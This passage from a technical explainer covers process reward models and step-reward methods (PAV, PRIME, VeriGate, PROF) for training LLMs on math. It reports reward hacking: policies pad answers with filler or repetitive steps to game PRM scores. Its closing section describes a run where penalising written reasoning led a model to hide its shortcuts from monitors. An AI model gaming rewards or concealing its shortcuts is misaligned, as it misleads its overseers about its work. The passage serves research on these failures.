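If the values are 0.5 at the start and then 0.8, 0.6 and 1, the three steps earn 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5. The intermediate values always cancel:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (z − Vₙ₋₁) = z − V₀

This reward leaves the best policy unchanged because V₀ doesn't depend on anything the policy being trained generates, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved. Adding the outcome reward only changes the scale.

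The difference is in the timing. Methods such as PPO make a step more or less probable according to the rewards from that step onwards, which here add up to z − Vₜ₋₁. The second step in the example gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, where outcome reward alone would give it 1. Because Vₜ₋₁ was fixed before the step, subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the policy update, and it reduces the noise. If the developer discounts later rewards, or counts only a step's own reward, the second step gets something closer to −0.2. This penalizes the step immediately for the drop in V, even though the final answer was correct.

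Spurious solutions still earn reward. With the earlier rollout counts for x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 and a starting value of 0.75, the seven steps of the running example earn 0, 0, 0.125, −0.75, −0.125, 0.75 and 0.25. The step that loses the minus sign is penalised by 0.75, but the wrong factorisation earns all of that back. The total is 0.25, the same as a flawless solution would earn.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a simple formula for the problem. If a policy reasons soundly with probability s, and its flawed reasoning reaches the right answer with probability ε, then

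success rate ≈ s + ε(1 − s)

With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the success rate is 0.6. The policy can reach 0.7 by raising s to 0.625, or by raising ε to 0.4 without reasoning any better. Rewarding changes in value credits both improvements equally.

Rewarding the raw values is worse, because they don't cancel. The three steps above would earn 0.8 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.4, and a policy that first restated the problem would earn another 0.5 for a step that achieved nothing. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, saw a very similar result when they used a second policy's raw values as step rewards. The trained policy began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". It sometimes went on to get the answer right, but when asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it wrote down the correct formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

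### When the value estimates are wrong

In practice, the values come from a learned model that makes mistakes. If the developer rewards each step by the change in the model's score, and replaces the final score with the checked outcome z, the intermediate scores and their errors cancel in the sum. The total reward is z minus the model's score for the problem before any steps, so even a useless value model leaves the best policy unchanged. It can still slow or stall training by assigning credit to the wrong steps.

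This protection is easy to lose. If the last score also comes from the model, the policy is rewarded for any ending that the model overrates. If the model predicts each step's reward directly, its errors add up, so overrating twenty filler steps by 0.02 each adds 0.4 to the total. Summing the scores of a PRM that judges correctness is even riskier, because twenty trivially correct steps can earn nearly twenty points. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) makes this criticism of methods that sum step rewards. It describes one alternative, PURE, which transforms the step rewards before combining them with checked outcomes.

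### Process advantage verifiers

Before 2024, step rewards from automatic labels had added little. Math-Shepherd's gained about one to two points over an ORM, and Setlur and colleagues put the usual gain at 1–2%. They argued that developers were rewarding the wrong quantity, and proposed this reward for a step:

effective reward = value under the policy in training + α · (change in value under a prover)

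The prover is a separate policy, and a process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict the prover's progress at each step.

The prover must differ from the policy being trained, because the algorithm already estimates the policy's own changes in value from outcomes. Adding them again makes the update larger without changing its direction. A prover that can solve the problem from any point, or one that always fails, is also no use because no step changes its chance of success.

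One way to get a suitable prover is to let the policy make K attempts and count a success if any is right. If the policy succeeds with probability Q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, which is also the chance that a prefix gets a positive hard label from K rollouts. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one candidate step and 30% after another. A best-of-4 prover would succeed 34% and 76% of the time, so the gap doubles. With best-of-32, the rates are 97% and almost 100%, so the gap nearly disappears. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

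Setlur and colleagues also prove that, for small updates, the improvement in the policy is at least proportional to

variance of the prover's progress + average of (prover's progress × policy's progress)

where both are taken over the steps that the policy might write next. The prover should distinguish those steps sharply, without disagreeing too much with the policy about which are good.

That second condition is necessary because the cancellation no longer fully applies. The update credits each step with its own progress under the prover but omits the prover's later gains and losses. Suppose the prover succeeds half the time from some prefix. After a step that squares both sides, the prover's chance of success rises to 0.8 and the policy's is 0.3. After a step that avoids squaring, the prover's chance falls to 0.2 and the policy's is 0.5. With α = 1, adding the prover's change to the policy's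 chance gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for squaring and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the other step. The update favours squaring, although the policy currently succeeds more often without it.

Setlur and colleagues nevertheless got good results when they trained Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Adding PAV rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over an ORM alone and matched the ORM's accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the ORM-trained policy solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, which suggests that its attempts had become too alike. The PAV-trained policy did not show this decline. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better one for both policies, even though they overtook it after a few updates.

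*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* gives some outside support. On PRMBench, PRMs trained on this kind of label scored 49.6, compared with 38.8 for PRMs trained on ordinary rollout labels for the same 80,000 solutions. On MATH500, the scores were 47.2% and 45.4%. These labels took 2.4 times as many generated tokens as the rollout labels.

None of this addresses flawed reasoning, and Setlur and colleagues don't intend it to. They argue that step rewards should serve only to help the policy reach right answers, and that it may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on the way.

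### PRIME

A PRM trained before reinforcement learning has not been trained on the text that the policy will write later. Retraining it on fresh rollout labels during reinforcement learning would take a lot of compute. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with PRIME, which uses an implicit PRM, whose step scores come from the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities. Training an implicit PRM requires only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning already produces.

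The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one model. In each round, the policy writes several solutions per problem (four in the main experiment), and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. The PRM scores every token of the remaining solutions and then trains on their outcome labels. Finally, PPO's update rule changes the policy, using this advantage for token t of solution i:

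advantage = Σ from s = t onwards of γ^(s−t) · (token reward at s − average token reward of the other solutions) + (outcome − average outcome of the other solutions)

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Cui and colleagues compute the two parts separately because mixing the raw rewards can make training unstable.

"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" compares its method, PRIME, with the same algorithm using outcome rewards alone, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. It reports averages over five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

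| Training | Updates | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 28.8 |
| Outcomes only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

The fair comparison between PRIME and training on outcome rewards alone is at 240 updates, where PRIME leads by 4.1 points. By then, outcome rewards alone had produced two thirds of PRIME's gain. Cui and colleagues' headline figure of 6.9% refers to rewards on the training problems, and the 15.1-point improvement over the starting model includes everything that outcome rewards would have contributed over 592 updates. The evidence for PRIME is most convincing early in training, when 80 updates with PRIME match the result of 240 without step rewards, although the next 80 brought no progress.

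The token rewards in PRIME add up to the PRM's own estimate of the outcome rather than the checked outcome, so the policy is partly trained to maximize a learned score. Constantly retraining the PRM keeps that score close to the real outcomes, and Cui and colleagues report that this was essential. But retraining can't make the PRM better at locating errors than outcome labels allow, and the EurusPRMs, from the same developers, scored poorly on ProcessBench.

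*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, using a PRM that learns from pairs of attempts at the same task. The paper describes PRIME as suitable only for outcomes that are either right or wrong, but PRIME's coding reward is the share of tests a program passes.

### Weighted sums

The most obvious way to use both signals is to add them:

R = λ · process + (1 − λ) · outcome

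The weight λ on the process score determines which kind of flawed solution earns more reward. Suppose a perfect judge supplies the process score, which is the share of sound steps. The running example reaches the right answer with three sound steps out of seven. A second solution does the algebra correctly for six steps but then fails to reject the false root 1, so its answer is wrong. At λ = 0.5, the running example gets 0.71 and the second solution gets 0.43. At λ = 0.9, they get 0.49 and 0.77. Their rewards are equal at λ = 0.7.

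Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested three reward weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using GSM8K and GRPO. Their process score is the share of steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. This score doesn't require a PRM. It isn't independent of the final answer, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces that answer.

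| Process weight λ | Test accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (share of 45 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 57.4 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3 | not reported |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8 | 0.40 |
| No training | 33.1 | 0.56 |

Accuracy mostly rose with the weight on the process score. Training on the process score alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, with long chains of steps that contradicted each other. The paper's abstract says process-only training improved step validity, but its table shows the opposite. Giving the outcome reward a tenth of the weight seems to have restored most of the lost validity. However, with 45 solutions per condition, the gap between 0.60 and 0.40 is only nine solutions.

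Adding a small process reward did worse than adding none, at 49.3% against 53.8%. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted. They give only one figure per setting, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the difference. GRPO may also be a cause, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of solutions. When all five solutions to a problem are wrong, only the process scores differ, and the division cancels their weight, so a small weight doesn't guarantee a small influence. For example, process scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become advantages of about −1.6, 0, 0, 0 and 1.6 whether λ is 0.1 or 1.

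Matching steps to a reference solution is also much harder for a policy to exploit than a PRM. When Ye and colleagues added a PRM's average step score to the outcome reward, all three policies they tried were less accurate than with outcome-only training.

### VeriGate

A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled solution is wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how often this happens with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. On MATH, 45.6% of the training problems gave no reward, and after one pass of GRPO the share was still 39.9%.

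VeriGate uses step scores only for these problems. If some solutions in a group are right and others wrong, it applies ordinary GRPO to the outcomes. If all are right, it leaves the PRM out. If all are wrong, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₙ

VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation to get each step's advantage.

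Summing later scores gives a step credit for what follows from it, but it also favours long solutions. Suppose one wrong solution has four steps, another has eight, and every step scores 0.5. The first step gets an advantage of 0.1 in the short solution and 1.9 in the long one. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that the advantages stay the same if the policy finds a trick that shifts or rescales all the sums cⱼ for a problem equally. The proof doesn't cover a trick that raises every step score by the same amount, because that raises the sums more for steps with more steps after them.

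These are the average accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy over six mathematics benchmarks, after training on MATH:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Outcomes only (Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, on every problem | 21.7 |
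| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate matters far more than the formula behind it. It raises even the crude product of step scores from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate improves on GRPO by 3.0 points with the smaller policy and 1.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper reports these gains as about 20% and 12% because it averages the relative improvements on each benchmark, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME counts as 50%. More than two thirds of the smaller policy's gain comes from AMC alone, and Dr. GRPO gets more than half of the gain without a PRM.

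In a separate test, Agrawal, Liu and Huang added the outcome to every step's score on all problems, trying five weights. No weight helped consistently, and some lowered accuracy on GSM8K and AMC.

Because of the gate, VeriGate also does nothing about spurious solutions. Any group that contains the running example contains a right answer, so the PRM never scores that group.

### PROF

Ye and colleagues take the opposite approach with PROF, which uses the PRM mainly to select among correct solutions and never puts its scores in the reward. The policy generates more solutions than it needs, and PROF separates the correct from the incorrect. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores, after penalising those that have only one step or too many. It keeps incorrect solutions either at random (PROF-POS) or by lowest average score (PROF-BOTH). GRPO then trains the policy on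 the remaining solutions with outcome rewards. Uesato and colleagues similarly trained a policy on its ORM's top choices, which reduced its reasoning errors.

| Policy | GRPO | Weighted sum | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

These are average accuracies in percent over five mathematics benchmarks. In their conference abstract, Ye and colleagues highlight a gain of over 4% compared with weighted sums. Outcome-only GRPO is a stronger baseline, and the best version of PROF beats it by 1.8 to 3.0 points. PROF needs extra sampling, but Ye and colleagues report that it was still more accurate when GRPO had the same computing budget. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter PRM with a much weaker one lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's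 accuracy by less than a point.

The filter is not very selective. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, flagged flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions that reached the right answer. Discarding the half of these solutions with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

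The filter also has fewer right solutions to choose from on hard problems. PROF tries to keep equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so if it keeps eight of 16, it aims for four of each. If ten are right, it can drop the six worst. If only three are right, it keeps all three, including any that reached the answer through faulty reasoning. Even so, Ye and colleagues found that PROF's accuracy advantage over GRPO was especially clear on harder problems.

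After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the PROF policy and 8% of those from the GRPO policy. This difference is small, and most of the improvement from the original 26% seems to come from ordinary training on outcomes, although the original figure was measured on different problems.

### How policies exploit step scores

When Ye and colleagues used the weighted sum, the policy's output soon lost nearly all its variety and its solutions kept getting longer. The policy had learned to raise its average step score by adding wordy, repetitive steps. In Rahman and colleagues' work, policies instead appended a problem they had already solved, but both strategies work by adding text that easily earns a high score from the PRM.

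Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained policies on 2,969 MATH problems for which all the sampled answers had been wrong. One policy's reward was the product of the step scores from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. They then scored the same solutions with the Math-Shepherd PRM, which they had not used in training.

| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the other PRM | Right answers |
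|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The policy optimized for the PRM's score more than doubled VeriGate's figure without solving noticeably more problems. Its wrong but highly rated solutions were longer than its other wrong solutions and full of repeated stock words. The results in the second column are less bad than they look, because the Math-Shepherd PRM is unreliable at evaluating solutions to hard problems, and a product of scores tends to be lower for solutions with more steps.

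The exploited score still contained some useful information. On MATH500, this policy reached 36.4%, compared with 35.0% for VeriGate and 20.0% for a policy trained on the same hard problems with outcomes alone. Even a flawed PRM can improve results substantially when outcomes provide almost no signal.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, on checked outcomes at large scale. It left out PRMs, partly because they can be exploited. Cui and colleagues describe three obstacles to using PRMs and say that DeepSeek had reached similar conclusions. First, reasoning has no natural division into steps, and it's unclear how to label a step that is wrong but helps rule out an approach. Second, a fixed PRM is prone to exploitation, while updating one requires new step labels for everything the policy writes. Third, training a separate PRM takes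 a lot of data and computation before reinforcement learning can start.

Later work has weakened some of these objections. PRIME updates its PRM without step labels or a separate training stage. It also scores tokens, which removes the need to define steps. VeriGate and PROF use a fixed, imperfect PRM and limit the harm it can do. But VeriGate still splits solutions at blank lines, and its developers list poor splitting as a weakness. The policies in all these experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, so we can infer little from them about whether step rewards would justify the extra computation in training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek later trained a policy against a learned verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, but that verifier scores whole proofs.

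### A penalty on written reasoning

Process objectives add a risk that answer checks don't have, because they reward or punish what the policy writes about its work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

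Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while those the model discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

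In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the cheating-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused that wording to disappear in the original run. We can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be elsewhere.

An answer checker, by contrast, compares only final answers, so a policy gains no reward by hiding how it reached them. Rollout values are nearly as safe, since a change of wording raises the reward only if it makes the continuations succeed more often. After the lost minus sign in the running example, most rollouts fail whether or not the policy expresses uncertainty about the step. Outcome rewards do reinforce a shortcut that leads to the right answer, but they put no direct pressure on the policy to conceal it.

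That difference shrinks when a PRM replaces the rollouts. The PRM is trained on answer correctness, but its scores depend on the text, and in VeriGate's experiments certain stock words went with undeserved high scores. Suppose a policy writes "I'll guess 5 and check it", and the PRM gives this a lower score than a confident derivation that happens to be wrong. Training would then favour the derivation, and readers would lose a useful admission that the policy was guessing. PROF's filter could have the same effect more slowly, because it uses the same kind of score to select among right answers. The experiments with PAVs, PRIME, VeriGate and PROF measured accuracy and sometimes reasoning errors, but not whether policies became less open about guessing.
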